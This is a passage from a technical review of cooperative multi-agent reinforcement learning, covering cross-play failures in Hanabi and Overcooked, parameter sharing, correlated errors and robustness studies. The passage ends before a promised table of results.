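The self-play scores are almost identical, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07, so an agent's score with familiar partners was almost no guide to its score with unfamiliar ones. Other-play barely lowered self-play scores, so the agents did not need the codes that made them incompatible in order to play well. However, the 12 agents had four different network designs, so the gap of more than 21 points does not come from random numbers alone. Agents trained with other-play can also still develop codes that treat all colors alike. One of them used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

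Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee success with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with an existing self-play agent. The self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds, but it scored 9.15 with people, compared with 15.75 for the other-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 shuffled decks, and the other-play agent did better on 15 and worse on three.

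Carroll and colleagues studied human partners in more detail with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They recorded people playing together and trained two models to imitate them, each on a separate half of the data. One model could serve as a training partner, and they kept the other, the "proxy human", for testing. They also trained an agent with the proxy human, as a baseline that approximates the best response to it.

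Agents trained by self-play scored much better with each other than with the proxy human. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the proxy human was a weaker cook, and even the baseline agent scored lower with it than self-play agents did with each other. But the self-play agents fell far below the baseline and struggled to match an agent that imitated people. Agents trained with the other human model came closer to the baseline. With real people, the pattern was similar but weaker. Researchers still use Overcooked for such tests. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), a new training method beat earlier ones on the five original kitchens when the agents were paired with models of human players.

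Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner, which helps separate the possible causes because it does not learn from training data. At every step, it computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took its own first action, observed what its partner did and planned again. It scored better than the self-play agents when paired with itself, but its score dropped sharply with the proxy human. Lack of practice in unfamiliar states can't explain the drop, since the planner made a new plan from whatever state it was in. The drop occurred because it always planned as if its partner would carry out the other half of the plan. The researchers could run this test in only two kitchens, but it shows that a wrong expectation about a partner is enough to cause a large drop in score.

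### Agreeing on the recipe is not enough

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) repeats the cross-play test in a cooking game with several equally good plans. Two cooks can make any one of three dishes. Each dish needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, so the cooks have to work on the same dish, and they can't talk.

The researchers trained pairs with IPPO, a counterpart of MAPPO in which each agent learns its own value estimates without a central critic. The pairs succeeded in 100 percent of episodes with their training partners and in 18.75 percent with unseen ones. Agents choosing different dishes explains much of the drop, but probably not all of it. With nine agents and three dishes, at least a quarter of mixed pairs must prefer the same dish, so a success rate below 25 percent suggests that some of those pairs also failed. Biswas and colleagues checked this and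 found that agents from different runs often failed even when they had settled on the same dish. They attribute the failures to signals unrelated to cooking that training partners had developed with each other.

Biswas and colleagues propose nested training as an alternative. They begin with simple hand-written cooks, each committed to one dish. They train a set of agents with several of these fixed cooks, so that the agents learn to watch and follow their partners. Then they freeze those agents and train a final agent with them. Because the partners stay fixed at each stage, the learner can't develop a private code with them. Biswas and colleagues prove that no such code arises if the hand-written cooks have none and if a single policy can do as well as possible with every partner in the set.

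Across six agent designs, performance with nested training dropped by 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points from seen to unseen partners, compared with 81.25 points for IPPO. This comparison overstates the advantage of nested training because the two methods were tested with different kinds of unseen partners. The IPPO agents were paired with other IPPO agents, which had fixed conventions, while the nested agents were paired with partners that had learned to follow.

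A fairer comparison in the same paper uses the same test partners for both training methods. The six designs succeeded in 35 to 63 percent of episodes with unseen partners that adapt when trained only with the fixed cooks, and in 68 to 92 percent with nested training. Agents that had practiced only with fixed cooks seldom committed to a dish first, and neither did their partners, so the pairs often got stuck. Practicing with several fixed cooks was therefore not enough to prepare an agent for a partner that also waits to see what the other will do.

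In a test with 25 people, the nested agent completed 79.6 percent of episodes, compared with 52.0 percent for the strongest competing agent. The nested agent also improved over the five episodes of a round, while its competitor did not.

### Where conventions sit inside a policy

A low cross-play score shows that two agents have incompatible conventions, but not what they are. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, published in October, found a way to locate them in Hanabi. Whenever a player plays a card, the hints received and the cards in view determine the exact probability that the play will fail. A player that uses only this literal information should fail about that often. If its plays fail less often, it is probably getting information some other way. The researchers call the difference the convention gap:

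$$\Delta = \text{average predicted failure rate} - \text{actual failure rate}$$

A positive gap does not prove that the players share a code, because a partner that merely tends to hint at playable cards would also produce such a gap. But the measure gives the expected results for agents with known habits. Fukushima and Puphal applied it to five levels of agents trained by off-belief learning, which trains the first level to take hints literally and lets each later level infer more from them. The gap rose from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5.

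One habit accounts for three quarters of the gap at level 5. When a partner has just pointed out a card's color, the agent often plays that card at once, although it may not know the card's rank. If the hint conveyed only color, 41.1 percent of these plays should fail, but only 0.8 percent do, because the hint has come to mean that the card should be played.

The researchers then blocked conventions to measure how much they contributed to the score. Forbidding both players to play a card immediately after a color hint lowered the score from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents often played the card a turn later instead, so the hint kept its meaning and the team mostly lost time. The researchers also blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap. Blocking them one at a time produced losses that added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points,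 because fewer substitutes were left.

This may help explain why partners from another run do so much damage. A partner that lacks one convention might do a team little harm, but a partner from another run may differ in many conventions at once. Blocking probably also understates the harm, since a blocked play only delays the team, while a misread hint can make an agent play the wrong card.

Human players had an even larger gap, 26.16 points, and used a convention that the agents almost never used. In the clearest case, a hint about one card prompts a player to play a different card that nobody has hinted at. These plays should fail 69.6 percent of the time but failed only 5.7 percent. The players came from an online community that teaches its conventions, so the figures do not describe casual players.

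### Stating the convention in words

If incompatible conventions cause the losses, telling an agent its partner's convention should remove most of them. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) tests this. The researchers gave large language models a programming environment and two hours to write a program that plays Hanabi. The models could test their programs only in self-play, and the finished programs ran without the models' help. Some models also received a text describing the basic conventions of a community of human players. The researchers then paired the programs with a bot that follows those conventions and scores 21.05 when it plays with itself.

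| Player | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human-convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with a strong bonus for varied actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Program by GPT-5.6 Sol, no conventions given | 21.93 | 18.74 | 7.42 |
| Program by GPT-5.6 Sol, conventions given | 18.59 | 18.26 | 18.54 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
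| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |

Comparing the two programs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote helps separate playing skill from knowledge of a partner's conventions. The program written with the text scored over three points lower in self-play than the one written without it, but eleven points higher with the bot because it interpreted the bot's hints correctly.

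The guided network's results support the same conclusion for reinforcement learning. It learned through the same IPPO method with a bonus for varied actions, plus a reward for choosing the same actions as the program. Its self-play score barely changed, but its score with the bot rose from 4.41 to 21.97. Ordinary training can therefore produce a network that works with this bot, but without guidance the network settles on a different convention.

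The table also shows that agents with a small cross-play gap can still fail with a partner that follows a different convention. IPPO with the bonus has almost no cross-play gap, yet it does almost as badly with the bot as plain IPPO. Its separate runs evidently arrive at compatible conventions, so an agent from one run can work with an agent from another without adapting.

Language models also have knowledge that agents trained from scratch lack. When Chirra and colleagues tested the models on the community's conventions, the models scored 83 to 89 percent for recall. This may be why even the programs written without the text did better with the bot than IPPO did.

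### A team that coped with a stranger

Some teams do not depend on their training partners. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, tested IPPO in a simulation where two drones chase moving targets and two observers help find them. The original team scored 125 on average. They then replaced one member in each episode with an agent trained with a different algorithm, and the average was 129.

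They compared this with a method that changed each agent's teammates between episodes during training, choosing among agents that used three different learning algorithms. Agents trained this way scored 175 with the unfamiliar member, but the difference from IPPO was not statistically significant, and the method needed three times as many training steps in total.

This result is direct evidence against the idea that training with one set of partners always makes agents brittle. The team had four agents in two different roles, and the replacement was trained with a different algorithm, which should be a harder test than using another run of the same one. A collapse like that of the IPPO cooks should have been easy to see.

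A moderate loss would not have been detectable, because the scores varied so much between episodes that their standard deviations, 142 and 154, were larger than the averages. If each average came from 100 episodes, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 41 points, or a third of the score. The agents also received individual rewards for their own roles, so they had less reason to rely on one another than agents that share a single reward.

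LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent learning protects the agents. Each agent's teammates are also learning, so they keep changing during training, which may stop the agent from adapting to one particular partner. But the IPPO agents in the cooking game and in Hanabi also trained with teammates that were still learning, and they had large cross-play gaps.

The task is a more likely explanation. When an observer spots a target, the simulator shows it to nearby drones, so the agents don't need to invent a signal or agree on what it means. An observer trained with another algorithm helps the drones in the same way as the original one. In this respect, the drones are more like the apple collectors of Lanctot and colleagues than like Hanabi players.

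### What self-play can guarantee

Self-play has produced players that beat strangers at chess, Go and poker, so it can't be enough on its own to make cooperative policies break when a teammate deviates. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent that departs from its best strategy can only help the other player. Carroll and colleagues illustrate how cooperation differs with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, it expects 8 points and gets 1 when its partner makes a mistake.

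MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, extend the guarantee to some games with more players. They define a player's vulnerability as the most it can lose when new players replace the ones it trained with:

$$\text{Vul}_i = u_i(s) - \min_{s'_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s'_{-i})$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, $s$ is the set of strategies that emerged from training, and $s'_{-i}$ ranges over the strategies the new players might use. The idea is to approximate the game by a set of two-player contests, one for each pair of players, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $\delta$ be the largest error this makes in anyone's payoff. Let $\gamma$ be the most that any player could gain in a single contest by changing its strategy alone. For $n$ players, the bound is

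$$\text{Vul}_i \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

An opponent can hurt player $i$ in a contest only by gaining the same amount itself, so player $i$ loses at most $\gamma$ in each of at most $n-1$ contests. The term $2\delta$ covers the approximation error in the payoff before and after the new players arrive.

MacQueen and Wright tested the bound in a three-player version of a small poker game by comparing strategies from 900 training runs in 30 groups. The bound worked well. It was on average 2.5 times the largest actual loss, and both were small.

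They also tested a tiny version of Hanabi with three players. Only player 1 sees which of two hands has been dealt at random. Player 1 then sends one of two signals, and players 2 and 3 must both guess the hand correctly for everyone to earn 1 point. Either signal can stand for either hand, and over 30 training runs, some teams learned one code and some the other. When the researchers mixed players from different runs, the worst loss was about 1, the most a player could earn. If the runs were split evenly between the two codes, three players from different runs would all share a code only a quarter of the time.

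The bound for this game is also 1, with $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma$ close to zero, but the match means little because the bound is at least this large in every fully cooperative game with the same range of rewards. The approximation here gave every outcome a payoff of 0.5, which is never wrong by more than half a point. In any fully cooperative game, the approximation's payoffs always add up to the same total, while the true payoffs rise and fall together for the whole team. So $\delta$ is at least half the difference between the best and worst team rewards, and $2\delta$ is at least the whole difference. The bound therefore can never rule out a total loss for a team with one shared reward. It explains why self-play is safe in some competitive games, but it cannot distinguish a robust cooperative team from a brittle one.

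### Is central training to blame?

A team can become incompatible with strangers even when it trains without a central critic, and several of the clearest failures happened this way. The laser tag agents learned independently with separate networks. The cooks that fell from 100 to 18.75 percent used IPPO, as did the Hanabi agents that fell from 24.53 to 15.63. In tiny Hanabi, each player adjusted its strategy according to what it could have gained by acting differently.

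These agents all learned together with partners that were later replaced. When the training partners instead came from a mixture of policies, or were frozen before the learner met them, performance usually fell much less. Changing what the agents could learn from one another, as other-play does, also helped. Where a task needed no private agreement, as with the drones and the apple collectors, ordinary joint training did little or no visible harm.

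Central training could still make the problem worse. A critic that sees every agent's observations and actions might help a team find a delicate convention that independent learners would miss. Or central training might make no difference, since independent value estimates also average over the training partners' behavior. None of the studies cited here compares central and independent training when a partner is replaced. LeRoy and Kolb argue that decentralized learning may be more robust than researchers have assumed, but they did not test a central critic.

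Researchers could run a simple comparison by training several teams with MAPPO and several with IPPO, using the same networks and amount of experience, and checking that both groups reach similar self-play scores. They could then pair agents from different teams within each group. A larger cross-play gap for MAPPO would be evidence that the central critic makes agents worse at coordinating with new partners. Some agents should also play with a partner from outside both groups, because agents trained with one method can coordinate with each other and still fail with other partners.

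## How shared network weights and other training choices change robustness

Comparing MAPPO with IPPO isolates the effect of the central critic only if both methods handle network weights in the same way. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) used parameter sharing for both methods in all but one task, so a single network controlled the whole team. All members of such a team may make the same mistake at the same moment, whichever critic is used.

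### How one network learns from every agent

When agents have separate networks, agent 1's experience changes only agent 1's weights. With parameter sharing, each update adds up the experience of all $n$ agents. In a basic actor-critic method, the shared weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i, i)\; A(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\Big]$$

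Here $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the joint action was than the critic's estimate. The second $i$ in the policy is the agent's label, which some designers leave out.

Suppose agent 1 learns to retreat when an enemy comes close. The update changes the weights that every agent uses, so agent 4 also becomes more likely to retreat in a similar situation, even if it has never been in one. In a team of ten, the shared network gets ten times as much data as each agent's own network would.

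Agents that share a network can also share its errors. The network's response to an unfamiliar input depends on what it learned from other inputs. If that response is bad, later updates will correct it when the input comes up again in training, but a deviating teammate can produce inputs that never came up. If the network isn't given a label for each agent, two agents with the same history get exactly the same action probabilities, and agents with similar histories usually get similar ones. If they always take the action with the highest value, as QMIX agents do at deployment, they will all make the same mistake. Agents that sample actions from the policy may still differ by chance.

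One agent's unusual data may also harm the shared network during training. On most SMAC maps, units are dead in about 20 percent of the time steps in a batch, and the critic's inputs for dead units differ greatly from those for living ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that training on these inputs may damage the features the critic uses in general. They replaced each dead unit's input with zeros and the unit's label, which made the critic more accurate on the vast majority of maps and raised win rates. This fits their suggestion, but the change could have helped even if the damage had been limited to dead units.

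### Five agents and one unfamiliar input

Suppose five agents all receive a new kind of input, and each has a probability of 0.1 of responding wrongly. How often the team fails depends on whether the agents make their errors together:

| Outcome | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one agent wrong | 41% | 10% |
| At least three agents wrong | 0.9% | 10% |
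| All five agents wrong | 0.001% | 10% |

If five agents each fail in one case out of ten, all five fail together in one case out of 100,000 ($0.1^5$) when their errors are independent, but in one out of ten when their errors are identical. The average number of failures is the same either way, so testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Identical errors can help or hurt a team, depending on how many agents must respond correctly. If the task needs all five agents to respond correctly, a team with identical errors succeeds 90 percent of the time and one with independent errors only 59 percent. If one correct response is enough, the team with independent errors almost never fails, while the team with identical errors still fails 10 percent of the time. Shared errors therefore do the most harm in teams that rely on spare members, which should otherwise cope best with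 losing one.

Even a small overlap in errors makes it much more likely that all the agents fail together. Consider five agents that each err 10 percent of the time. If they all err or all succeed together in one case out of ten, and err independently in the other nine, all five fail in about 1 percent of cases. That is a thousand times as often as with fully independent errors.

In real teams, agents' errors are partly correlated. Agents that share weights usually receive different observations, and often different labels, so they won't always fail together. Agents with separate networks can still fail together. If none of them saw a teammate stay broken during training, they may all respond badly when it happens.

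### When copies have to do different things

Sharing can also be a problem when the right response differs between agents. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show this with the XOR game. Two agents each choose one of two actions and earn 1 point if their choices differ and nothing if they match. There is nothing to observe, so agents that share a policy without labels must choose the first action with the same probability $\alpha$. Their expected reward is

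$$\alpha(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\alpha = 2\alpha(1-\alpha) \le 0.5$$

Suppose two agents earn a point only when they choose different actions. If they share weights and have nothing to tell them apart, the best they can do is choose at random, which earns half the maximum on average. If they always choose the same action, they earn nothing. Two agents with separate policies can earn the full point by having one always choose the first action and the other always choose the second. Giving each agent a distinct label as input makes the same solution possible with shared weights.

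*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) extends the game to any even number of agents. A fixed half of the team must choose one action and the other half must choose the other. The best shared policy without labels earns $2/2^n$ of the maximum, or 0.2 percent for ten agents. This is an extreme case because the membership of each half is fixed. Copies do better when any split of the right size works, as with the five drones, where any two could climb.

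Covering for a broken teammate can pose the same problem. Suppose one of five agents fails and exactly one of the other four should take over its job. If the four are unlabeled copies with the same information, their best strategy in a single decision is for each to step in with probability 1/4, which gives a 42 percent chance that exactly one does. Otherwise, the job stays undone or several agents leave their own work to do it.

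The limit is less severe when agents can act more than once and remember what happened. In a repeated XOR game, two copies of the same policy can choose at random until their choices differ, then each repeat its last action. Their different histories let them keep acting differently, and on average they lose only about one point over ten rounds. Differences in position or viewpoint can also let copies divide the work.

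Fu and colleagues tested a longer version of the problem in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places, so one must step aside while the other crosses. Agents that shared a policy without labels scored −0.64 on average, while agents with labels or separate weights reached the best possible score of −0.48. QMIX and QPLEX, which use value decomposition, scored lower, at −1.18 and −1.48. Sharing alone doesn't explain those two scores, because Fu and colleagues prove that value decomposition can't represent the XOR payoffs even when the agents have separate networks.

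With separate weights, the agents solved the bridge with a convention that agent 1 always crossed first. Labels allow the same kind of solution, so a label that improves the self-play score may also give the team a new convention that partners from other runs don't share.

Fu and colleagues also trained agents that choose actions in turn, each seeing the choices already made. The second agent learned to cross when the first stepped aside and to wait when the first moved ahead. This should help with a partner that follows either convention, though they didn't test it with unfamiliar partners. The method also requires a channel for sending actions during execution.

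### Why designers share weights anyway

Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO teams with shared and separate weights on ten SMAC maps. The shared teams had the higher win rate on all ten, and on some maps the difference was enormous. Fu and colleagues report the same figures and add a version with shared weights but no labels, which helps separate the effects of sharing and labeling. These are five of the ten maps:

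| Battle | Shared weights with label | Shared weights without label | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 89.1% | 35.3% | 44.4% |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 96.9% | 86.5% | 78.4% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 88.3% | 79.9% | 11.4% |
| 10 mixed units against 12 (map MMM2) | 90.6% | 92.3% | 13.0% |

On MMM2, the label made little difference, so the rise in the win rate from 13.0 to about 90 percent comes from sharing weights. With five Marines against six, however, sharing weights without a label did slightly worse than using separate weights, and adding the label raised the win rate by more than 50 percentage points. Each figure is the median of six training runs.

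Teams with separate weights can win MMM2. Zhong and colleagues trained two methods with separate weights, HAPPO and HATRPO, which won 88.8 and 97.5 percent of battles, compared with 93.8 percent for MAPPO with shared weights. All three trained for 20 million time steps, twice as long as the teams in the table. HAPPO and HATRPO also update the agents one at a time, so each update can account for the changes already made to other agents.

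The order in which agents update can matter. Suppose two agents choose the numbers 1 and −1, and the reward is their product, −1. Each then changes its number in the direction that would raise the reward if the other stayed put. If both take a large step of three times the slope at once, their numbers become −2 and 2, and the reward falls to −4. If agent 1 moves to −2 first, agent 2 responds by moving to −7, and the reward rises to 14. With small steps, the simultaneous update would also have raised the reward.

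Sharing weights is also less useful in some other tasks. Fu and colleagues compared labeled agents with shared weights and agents with separate weights in six football exercises. Separate weights did clearly better in three, including an easy counterattack, where they raised the success rate from 79.5 to 92.4 percent. Shared weights did better in one, and the other two were nearly tied. Zhong and colleagues tested a simulated human body whose 17 joints are separate agents. MAPPO with shared weights failed completely, while HAPPO learned to walk.

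All these scores come from teams whose members behave as they did in training. The scores explain why designers share weights, but a team that wins more battles with its usual members may still lose more when one of them deviates.

### 82,620 tests of trained teams

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested weight sharing and 14 other training choices under disturbance. The researchers used three algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, on 18 tasks. In six tasks, two robotic hands handle objects. Another six involve groups of drones, three involve traffic and three involve voltage control in power grids. The researchers started from a default setup with separate weights and changed one training choice at a time.

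The total of 82,620 experiments is the product of 18 tasks, 34 versions of the training setup, 5 random seeds and 27 tests. It counts every test of a trained policy separately, so there were far fewer training runs. One of the 27 tests measured cooperation, which is the ordinary return without any disturbance. The other 26 measured robustness and resilience under each of 13 disturbances.

The researchers measured robustness as the return during the disturbance. To measure resilience, they started a new episode from the state the disturbance had produced and let every agent act normally. This nearly isolates the effect of unfamiliar states, because the teammates no longer deviate. Two drones could still reach a shared goal when the researchers added more and larger obstacles. But when the drones started close to the goal, one accelerated too fast and overshot it, and both had trouble settling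 there. They failed from this seemingly easier position, apparently because they had learned to approach from farther away.

Twelve of the disturbances changed either what agents observed or how they acted. These changes were random, chosen to look as harmful as possible at that moment, or chosen by a trained attacker. The researchers tested each kind in a weak form on all agents and in a stronger form on one agent. The thirteenth disturbance changed the environment, for example the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity, and the researchers reported the worst result from 50 random variations.

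Teams that scored well under ordinary conditions also tended to do well under mild disturbances. This relationship weakened as the disturbances did more damage, so a good training score is least useful for predicting the most serious failures.

Parameter sharing often lowered all three measures, and the overall effect was statistically significant. In an analysis of the best combination of settings for each task, however, sharing was beneficial, mainly because it worked well in traffic control. The researchers therefore recommend sharing weights among agents with similar observations and goals, and using separate weights for agents with different roles.

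The paper's main results list traffic among the environments where sharing weights hurts because different places in the road network need different strategies, but its later analysis describes the traffic agents as similar. Traffic is therefore weak evidence for the exception, though the exception makes sense in principle.

The researchers also checked the result by training MAPPO with and without shared weights on six standard tasks. Turning sharing off lowered the return from 18.6 to 11.6 in a SMAC battle between teams of three Marines. It raised the return from about 12,300 to 17,300 in a task where four agents control the legs of a simulated ant, and made almost no difference in two simple movement and communication tasks. These results support the claim that sharing suits some tasks better than others, but they don't address robustness because the tests had no disturbances.

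### Weaker teams or more fragile ones?

Sharing weights may have lowered robustness in this study only because it lowered scores overall, without making teams more sensitive to deviations. Suppose a team with separate weights scores 100 normally and 75 under a disturbance, while a team with shared weights scores 80 and 60. Sharing has lowered both cooperation and robustness, but each team loses a quarter of its normal score under the disturbance. The study compares each measure with its value under the default setup, and sharing often lowered the normal score too, so its averages can't rule out this explanation.

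One explanation in the paper is that sharing weights makes agents more vulnerable because it assumes they all follow the same policy. This resembles the problem of identical errors, but the experiments did not measure whether agents with shared weights fail together. Another explanation is that sharing may have lowered scores by making it harder for agents to learn different roles.

A more direct test would give all the agents in a team the same unfamiliar input and count how often they all respond wrongly. If each agent errs 10 percent of the time, two independent agents should err together about 1 percent of the time. A much higher rate in teams with shared weights than in teams with separate weights would be evidence of correlated errors. The two kinds of team would need similar scores under ordinary conditions, since otherwise one might just have worse agents.

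It is unclear which results the statistical test included. The paper states that HAPPO does not support parameter sharing, but the test compares 162 pairs of results, which matches 18 tasks, three measures and all three algorithms. Without HAPPO, there would be 108 pairs. Even if all 162 pairs are valid, they aren't independent, because the three measures for each task and algorithm come from the same trained teams.

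The study also has limits as evidence about a teammate that deviates for good. It included no value decomposition methods, so it can't tell us how sharing affects VDN or QMIX. And according to its main description, the disturbed agent followed the deviant policy only 20 percent of the time:

$$0.2\,\hat{\pi} + 0.8\,\pi$$

If the agent makes this choice independently at each step, its deviations last 1.25 steps on average. Such short deviations are much more like the memoryless exploration noise in training than like a robot's motor failure. An appendix describes one disturbance differently, with a trained attacker controlling the agent all the time. If that description is correct, one of the 13 disturbances was a lasting deviation, but the average across all 13 would still mostly reflect other problems.

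### Exploration, checkpoints and other settings

More exploration during training generally helped MAPPO and HAPPO on all three measures. Both methods explore by rewarding a policy for varying its actions. The researchers suggest that exploration takes the team into more states, which should help it recover after a disturbance. Teams can still settle on fairly predictable behavior by the end of training.

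MADDPG instead adds noise to its agents' actions throughout training, and the effect of increasing that noise depended on the task. On the whole, MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. The researchers attribute MADDPG's advantage with disturbed actions to its constant training noise. That explanation is plausible, but each disturbance is brief, so the agents get no practice with a teammate that never recovers.

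Robustness and resilience also kept changing after ordinary performance had leveled off, so the researchers used what they call early stopping. They tested the team regularly during training and saved the version with the highest combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, instead of the last version. In their analysis of combined settings, this raised robustness by 13.6 percent on average, cooperation by 2.9 percent and resilience by 2.5 percent.

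Some of this gain may be an artifact, because the researchers appear to have judged the saved version by the same scores they used to choose it. If ten saved versions were equally good and their test scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Testing the chosen version on new episodes, preferably with new kinds of disturbance, would give a fairer estimate. Choosing a version this way also requires designers to know during training which disturbances they care about.

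Letting the critic learn faster than the actors improved all three measures, as did replacing the ReLU activation function with Leaky ReLU. Turning off two standard training aids also helped on average: GAE, which reduces noise in advantage estimates, and PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets. But in the ant task, turning off either one lowered the return by almost a third.

With the best settings for each task, cooperation rose by 52.6 percent, robustness by 34.8 percent and resilience by 60.3 percent. The researchers again chose the settings using these three measures, so the figures are probably too high. In 9 of the 18 tasks, the training settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm. A comparison between MAPPO and IPPO, or between shared and separate weights, could therefore be misleading if researchers tune one side more carefully than the other.

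### Robust to trouble everywhere, fragile to trouble in one place

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that a team that copes with small errors by everyone often does not cope with a large error by one member. The study compared disturbances that affected one agent with disturbances that affected all agents, and results were less closely related across the two groups than within either one. It concludes that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not carry over to the other.

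The statistical test shows that the relationship is weaker, not that there is none, and the difference explains only about 3 percent of the variation in the correlations for robustness and 5 percent for resilience. The 12 disturbances form 66 distinct pairs, but the test has 144 data points, so it seems to count most pairs twice, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. Disturbance strength was also set to 0.1 for all agents and 0.2 for one agent, which could account for part of the difference.

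The type of disturbance made a larger difference. A team that handled disturbed actions well did not necessarily handle disturbed observations or a changed environment well. A shared network might respond correctly when a teammate acts strangely but still produce bad actions for every agent when sensor data are wrong. Good results with noise on all agents are a poor substitute for directly testing how a team copes with one deviating member.

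### Exploration in a population of copies

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) studied a less obvious danger of sharing, that every agent's exploration helps train the network all the others use. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbors. All agents used one network without labels and learned from one shared store of experience. Each observed only its own and its neighbors' last actions.

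More exploration in training led to less cooperation afterward, especially when the payoffs made cooperation riskier. During testing, learning was off and all teams had the same low level of randomness, so the difference came from what the network had learned. Its values remained stable, but the gap between those for cooperating and defecting shrank toward zero as exploration increased.

Weng and Lee argue that the shared network could not reconcile experience from agents in different situations and at different stages of learning. Four cooperative neighbors might indicate lasting cooperation at one point and random exploration at another, but the network receives the same input in both cases. When the researchers added the current exploration level and training progress to the input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased, which suggests that missing information was at least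 part of the problem. Adding only the exploration level was less reliable and worsened results when exploration was high.

Weng and Lee also divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. As exploration increased, cooperation became steadily harder to sustain in the fully shared population, while in the grouped population it partly recovered at high levels of exploration. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, and Weng and Lee counted cooperation as sustained at a rate of 55 percent for the shared population and only 15 percent for the groups. Each group's network also learned from a tenth as many agents. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that agents cooperate more when fewer of them share weights.

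The game's payoffs may also explain the defection. In one of the tested versions, an agent always gains 0.25 points in the current round by defecting against a neighbor, whatever that neighbor does. Cooperation benefits an agent only if it makes neighbors more cooperative later, and random exploration weakens that link. Learning to defect may therefore be a reasonable response to noisy neighbors rather than a failure of the shared network. Agents in a team with one common reward have no incentive to exploit each other this way, so these results may not apply to teams trained with MAPPO or QMIX. Weng and Lee also did not replace any agent after training, so their experiment does not show how a population of copies would respond to a single lasting deviator.

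## Experiments that separate unfamiliar states from incompatible conventions

A new partner usually exposes an agent to unfamiliar states and unexpected behavior at the same time. Gessler and colleagues changed only the states by having agents practice in situations that unfamiliar partners had produced, but never with those partners. This practice should close the cross-play gap if unfamiliar states cause it, but not if incompatible conventions do.

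### A game with no convention to disagree about

Agents can fail with strangers even in a game that needs no convention. In the Button Game, which Gessler and colleagues built to show this, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. One of $2N$ light bulbs then comes on, and Bob, who sees only the bulbs, has to name the animal. Both gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. If $x$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, pressing button $a$ lights bulb

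$$b = 2a + x$$

An even bulb therefore always means a cat and an odd one a dog, whichever button Alice presses, so Bob can be right every time with any Alice.

Agents from ten pairs trained separately by self-play answered correctly with their own partners but failed with members of other pairs. Each Alice had learned to favor particular buttons, so each Bob had practiced with only some of the bulbs. For example, if Alice always presses the same button out of ten, Bob practices with only two of the 20 bulbs. He can only guess on the other 18, and will be right about half the time.

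The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons at random, and this Bob scored perfectly with every partner. This changed his training partner as well as the states he saw, but a random Alice follows no convention he could learn, so it must have helped by lighting every bulb.

A low cross-play score is therefore not enough to show that two agents have incompatible conventions. This leaves the cause of some earlier failures uncertain. For example, the IPPO cooks of Biswas and colleagues failed even though they had settled on the same dish. The cause could have been unfamiliar states rather than private signals.

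### Practicing in states that strangers produced

In the original Overcooked kitchens, both cooks see everything, so neither has anything to tell the other. Agents still play badly with people there. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online and found that leaving plates on several counters could stop an agent from making progress. It would stay in a corner, or pick up an onion and put it down again, although it could still have done every step needed to make the next soup.

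To test whether unfamiliar states were the cause, the researchers trained ten policies with IPPO, each playing with a copy of itself. They then trained ten more with a procedure they call state augmentation, which repeats three steps ten times:

1. Pair the policies with one another and let each pair play several episodes.
2. Store every tenth state from these games in a common buffer.
3. Train each policy with its own copy again, starting every episode from a state drawn at random from the buffer.

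An agent may begin an episode in a kitchen that two strangers have left in an odd condition, but the partner next to it always follows the agent's own policy. Both groups trained for the same number of time steps. The table gives the average scores, with 20 points for each soup delivered:

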